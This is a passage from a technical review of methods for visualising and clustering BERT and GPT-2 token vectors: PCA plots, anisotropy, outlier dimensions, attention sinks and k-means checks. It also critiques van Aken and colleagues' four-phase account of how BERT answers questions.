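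Clusters also need interpreting. In *Identifying Introductions in Podcast Episodes from Automatically Generated Transcripts*, Jing, Schneck and colleagues (2021) made the same kind of plot for a BERT-base model they had trained to mark podcast introductions. At layer 1, they saw words with similar grammatical functions close together, including a cluster of verbs. Van Aken and colleagues had described the clusters in early layers as topical. Both descriptions may be right, since the texts and models differ, but neither group tested its description against the other. At layer 12, Jing and colleagues found that the introduction tokens formed their own cluster. Their output layer classifies each token from its vector at this last layer, so the vectors had to be separated to some degree.

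### Comparing plots across layers

Van Aken and colleagues built *VisBERT* to fit PCA separately for every sample and layer, so that it could handle new questions immediately. The points move as a user drags a slider through the layers, but some of that movement comes from refitting PCA at each layer.

If $u_1$ is a principal component, so is $-u_1$, so the plot can flip from left to right between layers without any change in the token vectors. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the vectors can rotate the axes by a large angle. If the second and third eigenvalues swap places, the vertical axis shows a different direction. The scale can also differ, because vectors may be more spread out in one layer than in the next. A user can therefore compare which tokens lie together in two plots, but cannot conclude from them that "detention" moved upwards or travelled a certain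 distance.

One remedy is to pool the vectors from all layers, fit a single pair of directions and use it for every plot, so that positions can be compared across layers. However, the layers with the greatest spread then have the most influence on the choice of directions. Unless the researcher centres each layer first, the largest difference in the pooled data may also be between layers instead of between tokens.

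Another is to keep the separate fits and align the plots afterwards. If $Y_\ell$ is the table of plotted coordinates at layer $\ell$, with one row per token, the researcher looks for the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings the next layer's plot closest to it:

$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \; \lVert Y_{\ell+1} R - Y_\ell \rVert_F^2$$

The solution is $R = UV^\top$, where $U \Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $Y_{\ell+1}^\top Y_\ell$. Applying $R$ removes arbitrary flips and rotations. The two plots may still show different planes of the 768-dimensional space, so a token's apparent movement can come partly from a change in its vector and partly from the change of plane.

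Whichever remedy they use, researchers should report the explained variance for each plot. A plane that retains 60% of the variance is a more reliable picture of the layer than one that retains 6%, especially for a short passage. Neither the 2019 paper nor *VisBERT* reports this figure.

### A plot that hides the meaning

Even a very high explained variance does not guarantee that the plot shows the property of interest. Take the eight vectors $(\pm 1, \pm 10, \pm 10)$, and suppose that the first coordinate is $+1$ for tokens in the answer and $-1$ for all others. The mean is zero and the covariance matrix is

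$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

PCA keeps the second and third coordinates and retains $200/201$ of the variance, or 99.5%. The plot shows four points at the corners of a square. At each corner, an answer token lies at the same point as a token that is not in the answer, so nobody could tell from the plot which tokens are in the answer.

A linear probe that uses only the sign of the first coordinate classifies all eight tokens correctly. BERT's answer head could also depend entirely on this coordinate, even though it contributes only half a percent of the variance. With the start vector $S = (5, 0, 0)$, each answer token scores 5 and each non-answer token scores −5, so the softmax makes each answer token $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as each non-answer token.

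### Anisotropy

Trained models do have very uneven spaces. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words at layer $\ell$:

$$A_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\frac{h_x^{(\ell)} \cdot h_y^{(\ell)}}{\lVert h_x^{(\ell)} \rVert \, \lVert h_y^{(\ell)} \rVert}\right]$$

If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, this average would be zero. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose to nearly 1 at layer 12, where the vectors for any two words pointed in almost the same direction. BERT's vectors also generally became more anisotropic with depth, although its second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last.

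A raw similarity score can mislead unless it is compared with the average for random words in the same layer. Two occurrences of "dog" with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are unusually different in a layer where random words average 0.99. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting each layer's random-word average from the raw scores in that layer.

Anisotropy does not necessarily distort a PCA plot. Cosine similarity depends on the vectors' directions from the origin, so a large shared offset raises it, but PCA subtracts that offset first. Coordinates that vary far more than the others, like the second and third in the eight-vector example, can distort the plot. PCA also uses straight-line distance, although Brunner and colleagues found that BERT stores a token's identity mostly in its vector's angle.

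### A few dimensions dominate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced anisotropy to individual coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so they could calculate how much each one contributed. They used an 85,000-token sample of Wikipedia and 500,000 random pairs of tokens. They deleted the coordinates with the highest variance, recalculated the straight-line distances and measured how well the new distances predicted the originals ($r^2$). An $r^2$ of 1 means the deletion did not change the pattern of distances.

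| Layer | BERT: average cosine | BERT: share from the top coordinate | BERT: $r^2$ without one coordinate | GPT-2: average cosine | GPT-2: $r^2$ without three coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.154 | 54% | 0.994 | 0.626 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0.234 | 79% | 0.994 | 0.589 | 0.257 |
| 6 | 0.382 | 79% | 0.988 | 0.485 | 0.090 |
| 9 | 0.380 | 74% | 0.925 | 0.466 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.396 | 82% | 0.762 | 0.498 | 0.022 |
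| 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.434 | 0.640 | 0.974 |
| 12 | 0.370 | 69% | 0.990 | 0.885 | 0.333 |

In BERT, one coordinate accounts for most of the anisotropy from layer 1 onwards, but straight-line distances between token vectors hardly depend on it until layer 10. At layer 11, the other 767 coordinates together predict only 43% of the variation in distance. In GPT-2, distances in layers 8 to 10 depend almost entirely on three coordinates.

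The published tables appear to contain copying or coding errors. For all four transformers in the study, the figures for deleting five coordinates are exactly the same as those for deleting three. The figures for cosine and straight-line distance are also identical for RoBERTa and XLNet, though they differ for BERT and GPT-2.

On this evidence, one outsized coordinate probably did not create the early and middle clusters in van Aken's BERT-base plots, and it probably did not distort the last layer's plot either. Van Aken and colleagues call the last layer 11 in one caption, but they seem to be counting from zero, so it is layer 12 in the table. However, Timkey and van Schijndel did not test models trained for question answering, or BERT-large, which van Aken used for HotpotQA.

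The dominant coordinates mostly respond to the full stop and to whichever token comes first. In layers where such a coordinate controls the distances between vectors, a PCA plot may mainly separate punctuation from words, even if the layer also contains much information about meaning.

### Whether the model needs these dimensions

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT Busters* that BERT uses its outlier dimensions, so deleting them is not an easy fix. They looked for dimensions where both the scale and the shift of a layer's final normalisation were at least three standard deviations from the average, in at least half the layers. BERT-base had two, 308 and 381. Dimension 308 has large values in most layers, and 381 stands out in layers 7 to 10.

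Kovaleva and colleagues set the scale and shift to zero for these two coordinates in all 12 layers, changing 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. BERT's loss at predicting masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. Disabling the same two coordinates in a fine-tuned BERT lowered its score on a sentence-similarity test by 44.1 points. When they were disabled before fine-tuning, the model recovered almost completely, so further training can make other coordinates serve the same function.

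Timkey and van Schijndel seem to have reached the opposite conclusion, that the dimensions dominating similarity do not dominate the model's behaviour. They zeroed one coordinate in one layer at a time, near the top of the network, and measured the change in the predicted words. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on similarity and its effect on predictions was extreme in XLNet, severe in GPT-2 and smaller in BERT. The two results are compatible because Kovaleva and colleagues disabled each coordinate throughout the network, and they too found little damage when they disabled the outliers in the last layer alone. BERT's later computations may depend on these coordinates even if their final values add little to the output.

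### What causes the outliers

In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) attributed the outliers to the position embeddings. In their copy of BERT-base, coordinate 557 held the smallest value in 96.6% of token vectors, and the embedding for the first position already had an outlier there. The outlier coordinates differ between released copies of BERT-base. They proposed that the first normalisation spreads the outlier to every token because all tokens share the same scale and shift, and that residual connections then carry it to higher layers.

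They also trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, with and without position embeddings, and only the version with them developed outliers. This doesn't prove that position embeddings cause the outliers, because the version without them also learned much less about language, which could explain why it had none. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts words, was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the standard version.

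Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, linked the outliers to how often a token occurs in the pre-training text. In BERT-base, the size of a token's value at coordinate 381 correlated most strongly with the token's frequency in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the coordinate also did the most harm. But for coordinate 308, the correlation was strong in the early layers and weak in the last ones, where disabling it did more harm to masked-word prediction. With the outliers disabled, BERT predicted too many common words and too few rare ones.

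Token frequency also doesn't fully explain the outliers. Puccetti and colleagues found them in a vision transformer, which processes image patches and has no vocabulary of common and rare words. They found none in models of protein sequences and audio, and suggest this may be because those models have small vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens.

Position and frequency are hard to separate in BERT because CLS always comes first and is also extremely common. Puccetti and colleagues repeated their analysis without CLS and SEP and saw the same overall trend, so those tokens cannot fully explain it.

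Anisotropy may have a more general cause than word frequency. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found it in models whose training should not be affected by uneven token frequencies, and in transformers for other kinds of data. An earlier paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), also found it in untrained layers, but cautioned that this experiment leaves out the dynamics of training. These results weaken the claim that word frequency is the sole cause of anisotropy, but they do not explain why particular coordinates in BERT become so large.

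### Corrections

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both estimated from a large sample of text. They compared the vectors' similarities with human ratings of word pairs on four datasets. Standardising improved the agreement in almost every layer, except in BERT's early layers. After standardisation, the later layers matched the human ratings about as well as the middle layers did, or better. Their apparent loss of word meaning had therefore come largely from a few coordinates that dominated the similarity score.

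Standardising the eight vectors gives $(\pm 1, \pm 1, \pm 1)$, the corners of a cube. Every plane through the centre then retains two thirds of the variance. This removes PCA's bias against the first coordinate, but leaves it no basis for choosing a plane that shows the answer. In a real model, standardising also enlarges coordinates that contain little except noise.

A second correction, called all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean and removes the first few principal components, about seven for a vector of 768 numbers. It suits similarity scores better than plots, because using it on the vectors of a single passage would remove both axes of van Aken's plot and leave the eighth and ninth components in their place.

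Other methods act on each vector separately. One replaces the coordinates with their ranks, so an outlier becomes the highest or lowest rank, however extreme its value. Another, which Luo and colleagues call clipping, sets the outlier coordinates to zero. Clipping made BERT's vector space nearly isotropic, but it raised the model's best accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.4% on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

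Showing PCA plots of the raw and standardised vectors side by side is probably most informative. A cluster that appears in both is unlikely to come from one or two outsized coordinates.

### GPT-2's first token and attention sinks

This problem was severe when van Aken and colleagues plotted GPT-2. In every layer except the embeddings, the first block and the last block, the first token formed one cluster and all the other tokens formed another. The first token was often the question word, but it also formed its own cluster when it was not. They removed the first token before running PCA on the rest.

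A single token can take over a principal component if it lies far enough from the others. At a distance $D$ from the centre of the other $n-1$ tokens, it adds

$$\frac{n-1}{n^2} D^2 \approx \frac{D^2}{n}$$

to the total variance. With 384 tokens, it accounts for about half the variance if $D$ is 20 times the typical distance of the other tokens from their centre. The first principal component then points almost directly at that token, and everything else shrinks into a small cloud.

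Timkey and van Schijndel later found the same boundary with a different measure. In GPT-2's layers 2 to 11, the vectors at the first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with one another, whatever the word was. At the other positions the average was 0.623.

Removing this token was reasonable. GPT-2's tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the vector at the first position contains nothing about the rest of the question or the passage, and masking it could not have hidden a step towards the answer.

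Van Aken and colleagues described the effect as GPT-2 paying particular attention to the first token, and later research supports this. Text-generating models direct a disproportionate share of their attention to a few tokens, called attention sinks, which usually have little to do with the meaning of the text. The vectors at these tokens tend to have massive activations, meaning a few coordinates with enormous values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which mainly studies the Llama and Qwen models, reports that these values can be several orders of magnitude above normal and occur only in intermediate layers, the same layers where GPT-2's first token stood apart. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) also finds values at the first position far outside the range of all other positions.

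The proposed link is normalisation. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, normalising a vector with a few enormous coordinates leaves a sparse vector that is nearly the same in every text, and attention heads can easily distinguish it from other vectors. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that in Llama-2-7B, the length of the first token's vector and the attention that token receives both jump at around layer 2. The timing fits this account but does not prove that one causes the other. BERT has a similar link. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled its outlier dimensions, the strong attention to special tokens and punctuation disappeared in their example.

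Researchers still disagree about how the massive values arise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to the normalisation and weights of one layer, where they appear abruptly. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one coordinate of the input to a single feed-forward network switches them on, and that an explanation from earlier in 2026 holds for only a few models. Others have tried to prevent sinks by changing the attention mechanism, for example with gated attention modules proposed in 2025.

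Anyone who repeats van Aken's plots on a current text-generating model should therefore look for sink tokens before fitting PCA. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that full stops, commas, line breaks and words such as "the" and "of" can also be sinks, so removing the first token may not be enough. In the hybrid models it examines, which replace some of the usual attention with a form that needs less computation, the token with the largest activation changes more often from one layer to the next, so a mask that works at one layer may leave a different token dominating the next layer's plot.

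## Clustering the token vectors in full dimension

Tokens that look close together on a PCA plot may be far apart in the layer's full vector space, so a cluster on the plot may not be real. To check their plots, van Aken and colleagues also clustered the full vectors with k-means, an algorithm that doesn't use labels.

### How k-means works

The researcher first chooses the number of clusters, $k$. The algorithm then divides the token vectors into groups $C_1, \dots, C_k$ with means $m_1, \dots, m_k$, and tries to make the squared distances to these means as small as possible:

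$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in C_c} \lVert h_i - m_c \rVert^2$$

K-means starts from $k$ means, often token vectors picked at random. It assigns every vector to its nearest mean, recomputes each mean as the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Neither step can increase $W$, but the result depends on the starting means and may be far from the best possible. Researchers therefore usually run k-means from several starts and keep the result with the lowest $W$.

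The algorithm always returns $k$ groups, even from an even cloud of points that contains none. It also favours groups of similar size. Splitting a group into parts $a$ and $b$, with $n_a$ and $n_b$ members, lowers $W$ by

$$\frac{n_a n_b}{n_a + n_b} \lVert m_a - m_b \rVert^2$$

Suppose a layer has one answer token and 380 others, and $k = 2$. Isolating the answer lowers $W$ by about $D^2$, where $D$ is its distance from the mean of the others. Cutting the others into two halves with means a distance $d$ apart lowers $W$ by about $95d^2$. So k-means isolates the answer only if $D$ is at least nearly ten times $d$. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) reports the same tendency toward clusters of similar size in speech data from three languages. K-means fit that data poorly because a few words are very common and most are rare.

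### The 2019 check

Van Aken and colleagues chose $k$ for k-means at each layer based on the number of clusters they had seen in the PCA plot. They report that the k-means clusters correspond to the plotted ones, but give no measure of the agreement.

Because $k$ came from the plot, the check could not reveal that a layer has more or fewer groups than the plot suggests. PCA and k-means also both work with squared distances. Once the overall mean $\mu$ is subtracted, the $k$ cluster means span at most $k-1$ directions, so the variance between clusters has an upper limit set by the principal components:

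$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{c=1}^{k} n_c \lVert m_c - \mu \rVert^2 \le \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_{k-1}$$

For three clusters, the limit is $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$, which is the variance that the plot retains. The two methods will therefore often agree, regardless of what the clusters mean.

The check still has some value. If a plot hid large differences between tokens, k-means would probably separate those tokens, so agreement between the clusters and the plot makes such differences less likely.

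The eight vectors $(\pm 1, \pm 10, \pm 10)$, whose first coordinate marks the answer tokens, show that clustering in full dimension can agree with a PCA plot and still fail to separate those tokens from the others. The plot has four clusters, so the researcher sets $k = 4$. The best k-means solution consists of the same four clusters, with $W = 8$, and each contains one answer token and one other token.

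Knowing that there are only two classes would not help. With $k = 2$, splitting the tokens into answer and non-answer gives $W = 1600$, while splitting them by the second coordinate gives $W = 808$, so k-means produces the second split.

### Stronger checks

A silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For token $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster:

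$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

A score near 1 means the token is well inside its cluster, and a score near 0 means it is on the border between clusters. A researcher can choose $k$ without looking at a plot by comparing the average score for different values of $k$. For the eight vectors, the average is 0.90 with four clusters and 0.42 with two.

Repeating k-means from new starts tests whether the clusters are stable. With the eight vectors, if two of the four starting means are at the same corner, the algorithm can split that corner into two clusters, merge two other corners into one, and stop at $W = 406$ instead of 8.

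If the tokens have known labels, the adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters match them. Let $A$ be the number of token pairs that share both a cluster and a label, $B$ the number that share a cluster, and $L$ the number that share a label. The number of matching pairs expected by chance is $E = BL/\binom{n}{2}$, and the index is

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{A - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(B + L) - E}$$

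Perfect agreement gives an index of 1, and random grouping gives 0 on average. For the four corners and the answer labels, $A = 0$, $B = 4$ and $L = 12$, so the index is −0.27. These clusters have an excellent silhouette score, yet they match the answer labels worse than chance. Van Aken and colleagues could have compared their clusters with both the sentence boundaries and the supporting-fact labels to see which the clusters matched more closely.

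A comparison with shuffled data tests whether the clusters depend on combinations of coordinates. The researcher shuffles each coordinate separately across the tokens. This preserves each coordinate's distribution, so any outlier dimension remains, but breaks the relationships between coordinates. If the shuffled vectors cluster equally well, a few coordinates with uneven values may be enough to explain the clusters. The eight vectors would usually still form four corners after shuffling.

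Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, avoided a circular choice of $k$ by using the number of categories in psychological studies of people. They clustered 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", from 34 categories in more than 40 models. Their main measure of agreement was adjusted mutual information, which is also corrected for chance and equals 1 for a perfect match. BERT-large scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models 100 times its size, though this figure is somewhat high because they reported each model's best layer. The clusters also missed finer distinctions, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. The similarity between an item's vector and its category's vector was only weakly related to how typical people considered the item.

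### Clusters in place of probes

Van Aken and colleagues clustered the tokens of one input at a time, so a cluster could reflect only that input. Clustering words from thousands of sentences can reveal groups that recur across texts.

*Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings* (Berger, 2020) proposed using such clusters in place of supervised probes, since one cluster might contain verbs and another place names. Berger ran k-means on 75,000 to 250,000 vectors from a layer of BERT-base, always with $k = 50$. He used several starts, kept the result with the lowest $W$, and found the clusters stable, partly because there were so many vectors.

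His visualisation tool shows how much the cluster of a word depends on its context. If $c(w, l)$ is the number of times word $w$ falls in cluster $l$, the tool calculates

$$p(w, l) = \frac{c(w, l)}{\sum_{j=1}^{50} c(w, j)}$$

A value of 1 means that the word is in the same cluster every time. A lower value can indicate that a word has several uses, such as "master", which can be a noun or an adjective. In the layer 9 vectors for a book about Scottish cathedrals, Berger found one cluster of mostly nouns and another of adjectives.

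Three computer science students tried the tool. They found parts of speech, dates and groups of words about religion and buildings, and one noticed that words were spread over more clusters in later layers. Inspecting clusters can suggest hypotheses but cannot replace a probe's score on held-out examples, because a user can nearly always find something that the words in a cluster have in common.

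### Asking people to label the clusters

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) had people judge the clusters systematically. They took 250,000 news sentences and removed function words and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. This left about 210,000 tokens, which they ran through BERT-base and divided into 1,000 clusters at each layer.

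They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every token in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger increases $W$ the least, a rule called Ward's criterion. The merges form a tree, so researchers can also examine how small groups combine into larger ones. Clustering 200,000 vectors this way takes about 400 GB of memory.

Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful, with substantial agreement (a Fleiss kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect). Of 187 clusters shown with their neighbour in the tree, 142 formed a meaningful group when combined with it. One such pair separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for sums of money. One cluster grouped "housekeeper" and "nanny" with "mothers" and "aunt", which Dalvi and colleagues took as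 evidence of gender bias.

The 87.1% is high, but annotators could call a cluster meaningful for any shared spelling, grammar or meaning. Dalvi and colleagues did not have them judge clusters from context-free word vectors or from a BERT with random weights. Context-free vectors also group related words, so without such a comparison it is unclear how much of the figure is due to BERT's processing of context.

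The study also raises doubts about k-means. Dalvi and colleagues tried assigning new words to the cluster with the nearest mean, as k-means does, but the results were inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes. A trained classifier did better, with a precision of 75% on held-out data. The researchers also found silhouette scores unreliable for choosing the number of clusters, so these scores may work less well on real token vectors than on the eight-vector example.

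### How the clusters change over the layers

Because labelling by hand was expensive, Dalvi and colleagues used automatic labels to compare layers. They matched a cluster to a category if 90% of its tokens belonged to that category. At the last layer, 297 of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech and 229 matched a pattern of capital letters. When the parts of speech were reduced to nine broad ones, about half of all clusters matched one.

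Clusters based on shared letter sequences were most common at layer 0 and became less common in higher layers. Clusters that matched parts of speech or phrase types were rare in the lower layers and common in the middle and upper ones. This agrees with the broad order that probes found, but the two results are less independent than they seem, because a classifier built on BERT supplied the grammatical labels.

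Dalvi and colleagues found that clusters matching WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, were most common at layer 0 and became rarer after the middle layers. Lower-layer clusters included words for family relations and directions in space. These results complicate their conclusion that lower layers capture shallow word features and higher layers capture meaning. They also lend some support, from a much larger sample of text, to van Aken's description of early clusters as topical.

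### Concept discovery in larger models

Later work calls such clusters latent concepts. *ConceptX* (2022) turned the method into a general framework that combines human labels with automatic ones. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) clustered CLS vectors together with the word vectors, so that the cluster containing a sentence's CLS vector can help explain the model's classification. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used the same clustering, with 400 groups, as the baseline for a newer method.

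Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) replaced clustering with a learned codebook in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*. A small network transforms each token vector and assigns it to the nearest of a fixed set of codebook vectors, and a second network learns to reconstruct the original vector from the assigned one. For 500,000 tokens, the method needed 2.5 GB of memory and k-means needed 17.5 GB. Hierarchical clustering needed 229 GB for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger sets.

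Yu and colleagues compared the concepts by removing each concept's direction from the vector used for classification and measuring how much the model's confidence changed. A larger change suggests the direction matters more to the prediction.

| Model and task | k-means | Hierarchical | Codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 0.499 | 0.484 | 0.493 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 0.483 | 0.481 | 0.466 |
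| Llama-2-7B, film reviews | 0.023 | 0.041 | 0.060 |
| Llama-2-7B, toxic comments | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.123 |

For RoBERTa, the closest of these models to BERT, k-means did slightly better than the alternatives on both tasks. The choice of method mattered more for Llama. K-means gave almost the same confidence changes with three random seeds, so the effect is stable, though the clusters may have had different members each time. Three language models judged how well the concepts matched the predictions. They ranked the codebook best in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, hierarchical clustering in 3 and k-means in 1.

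### Sentence constructions in BERT

When sentences have known labels, researchers can skip the clustering step and measure directly how far apart the labelled groups are. Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, did this for four grammatical patterns, with 200 sentences from fiction for each:

| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
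| Resultative | She painted the wall red |
| Caused-motion | He pushed the cart into the garage |
| Ditransitive | She gave him a book |
| Way | He fought his way to the top |

They used multidimensional scaling (MDS) to plot the CLS vectors from each layer of BERT-base, which they had not fine-tuned. MDS arranges points on a plane so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. The four groups overlapped in layers 1 and 2, began to separate in layer 3 and were most distinct in layers 4 and 5. The Way sentences formed the tightest group.

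Liu and Wu also compared distances within and between groups in the full space. Their measure, the Generalized Discrimination Value, is 0 for groups that overlap completely and, in its usual form, −1 for perfectly separated ones. Its best value was about −0.072, at layer 4. Separation in the full space therefore peaks where it does in the plots, but is far smaller than the plots suggest.

An MDS plot can show that sentences of one type have moved closer together relative to the others, but it can't reliably show how large the gap is, because no flat arrangement can preserve all 319,600 pairwise distances between 800 sentences. Classical MDS with straight-line distances gives the same picture as PCA, so it would not independently check a PCA plot. Liu and Wu call their method classical, but the software function they name normally adjusts the points step by step, usually from a random arrangement.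 That version can stretch distances as well as shrink them, so even a visible gap is weaker evidence than one on a PCA plot.

The plot also cannot show when the information first becomes available. Linear probes identified the construction with more than 90% accuracy at layer 2, where the groups still overlapped on the plot. This is the same problem as in the eight-vector example, but in a real model.

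The probe results for layer 1 may contain an error. Liu and Wu report accuracy near the chance level of 25% for every token, but the object in a Way sentence is always the word "way". A probe on the object that detected only this word, and chose at random among the other three constructions, would score about 50%. The same word could also account for much of the Way group's tightness, which Liu and Wu interpret as evidence of an abstract grammatical pattern. Replacing "way" with the mask token in every sentence would test how much of the separation remains without it.

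## Four phases in answering a question

Van Aken and colleagues use their probes and plots to describe four phases that a question passes through in BERT. Tokens first group by topic. Entities then group with the words that refer to or describe them. Next, the question's tokens group with the sentence that contains the relevant fact, and finally the answer moves away from all the other tokens. They report this sequence for all three datasets and illustrate it with two questions.

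The SQuAD question is "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" The passage begins by naming detention as one of the most common punishments in schools in those and other countries, so matching words is almost enough to find the answer. The bAbI question, "What is Emily afraid of?", requires a deduction, because no sentence directly connects Emily with the answer, cats.

| Phase | Layers | SQuAD question | bAbI question |
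|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Topical clusters | second layer | one cluster of school words, another of country words | names and animals cluster |
| 2. Entities with mentions and attributes | middle layers | "detention", "schools" and the countries that use detention | "Emily", "wolf" and "wolves" |
| 3. Question with supporting fact | about the third quarter | question joins the supporting fact | question joins "Wolves are afraid of cats" |
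| 4. Answer extraction | last layer | "detention" stands apart | "cats" stands apart |

*VisBERT* (van Aken et al.) estimates that phase 3 occurs in the third quarter of the network, which would be layers 7 to 9 in BERT-base and 13 to 18 in BERT-large.

### Topics and entities

Van Aken and colleagues compare the first phase to Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one vector whatever its context. In their view, BERT's early layers do the job of the embedding layer in earlier networks. They note in support that the probes for entities, coreference and relations score poorly in these layers. Low scores fit the idea that the vectors contain little context yet, but they don't show that the vectors are organised by topic. The bAbI example doesn't show this either, since names and animals differ in grammar as well as in topic.

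The clusters of the second phase contain words from different topics. For example, "detention" has little in common with "Singapore" except that the passage describes its use in Singapore's schools. *VisBERT* adds that the tokens of a multi-token name also cluster together at this stage. Van Aken and colleagues suggest that these clusters already favour entities relevant to the question.

The passage about Emily could help to test that suggestion, because it mentions a second wolf, Winona. If the cluster reflects only the relation "is a wolf", "Winona" should be in it too. If "Emily" joins and "Winona" does not, the question has probably had an effect, though "Emily" may also join because the word appears in the question. Van Aken and colleagues do not discuss where "Winona" falls.

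Van Aken and colleagues cite the rising entity, coreference and relation scores as probe evidence for this phase. But the plots show entities joining their mentions in the middle layers, while the coreference and relation scores peak later. The sentences in these probes also have no accompanying question.

### Matching the question to a fact

In the third phase, the model finds the relevant sentence, which is a large part of answering a question. In the bAbI plot, the question's tokens cluster with only one of its two supporting facts, "Wolves are afraid of cats". Van Aken and colleagues note that this fact decides the answer. Perhaps the vector at "Emily" already encodes that she is a wolf, so the model no longer needs the other sentence, but the plot cannot confirm this. *VisBERT* reports that questions with several steps can show a separate cluster for each step, but this example shows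 only one.

Shared words could explain the SQuAD cluster, since the question and the first sentence both mention the UK, Ireland and common punishments. This explanation works less well for bAbI, because four of the eight sentences contain "are afraid of" and only one of them clusters with the question.

Position may also play a part. "Wolves are afraid of cats" is the first sentence of its passage, and the SQuAD fact is almost certainly the first sentence of its own, since no other sentence mentions the UK or Ireland. BERT receives the passage straight after the question, so in both examples the matching sentence is the one nearest the question. "Emily is a wolf" comes sixth and does not join them. Nearby tokens exchange more context than distant ones, which could pull the question and the first sentence together. The segment vectors, which mark question and passage differently, would work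 against this. Moving the relevant fact to the end of the passage would show how much position matters.

The supporting-fact probe provides some evidence from more than two examples. Its score rises through the layers for both SQuAD and bAbI and is highest near the top. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned model's score never gets high and is close to that of the model without fine-tuning. In the first five layers, the probe predicts only the majority class. Van Aken and colleagues think BERT does badly on HotpotQA because it fails to identify the right facts. The low probe score is consistent with this explanation, but the longer and more difficult texts could also have lowered both the probe score and the answer score.

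The probe and the plots give different timings. In the plots, the question's tokens cluster with those of its supporting fact in the third quarter of the layers, and in some samples even earlier, but the probe works best in the last layers. On SQuAD, the probe's late rise may come only from the answer standing out in phase 4, since detecting the answer is enough to solve that task. The bAbI curve is better evidence because detecting the answer is not enough there.

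The probe tests whether a layer's vectors encode a sentence's relevance to the question, while the plot shows whether the sentence lies near the question. A sentence can be encoded as relevant without lying near the question, or lie near it for reasons unrelated to relevance.

### Separating the answer

In the last layers, most of the earlier clusters dissolve. The answer moves away from the other tokens, sometimes along with other candidate answers, and the remaining tokens form one or several uniform groups. Van Aken and colleagues also find that scores on the general language probes fall, most clearly in the HotpotQA model. They interpret this as a sign that the vectors have become specific to the task.

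The answer head requires some separation at the last layer, but that separation could be small, as in the eight-vector example, where PCA hid the answer completely. The plots show that in BERT the separation is large enough to appear among the directions of greatest variance.

For bAbI, the significance of phase 4 depends on the output head. Van Aken and colleagues trained some bAbI models to predict answer spans, adding all possible answers to the end of the passage because some do not occur in the text. They trained others to classify the whole input, which is the more common approach to bAbI and does not require the word "cats" to stand out. The paper does not make clear which kind of model produced the plots. If it was the classifier, the separation of "cats" is more surprising.

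In the SQuAD example, "detention" occurs three times in the passage, and the head has to select one occurrence. The caption mentions only "the answer token", so it is unclear whether all three move away together or only one does. If all three do, the last layer has singled out a word rather than a place in the text.

### GPT-2's last layer

Van Aken and colleagues also plotted GPT-2's last layer for the question about Emily, after masking the first token. The question and "Wolves are afraid of cats" lay apart from the rest of the passage, as they had in BERT, but so did the irrelevant sentence "Sheep are afraid of wolves". "Cats" stayed with the rest of its sentence. The researchers concluded that their analysis extends beyond BERT, and left probing GPT-2 to future work.

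GPT-2's design makes this conclusion doubtful. Its tokens cannot attend to later ones, and the question apparently came before the passage, since the first token was often the question word. The question's vectors therefore contain no information about the passage, so if they move towards a fact, the fact's relevance cannot be the reason.

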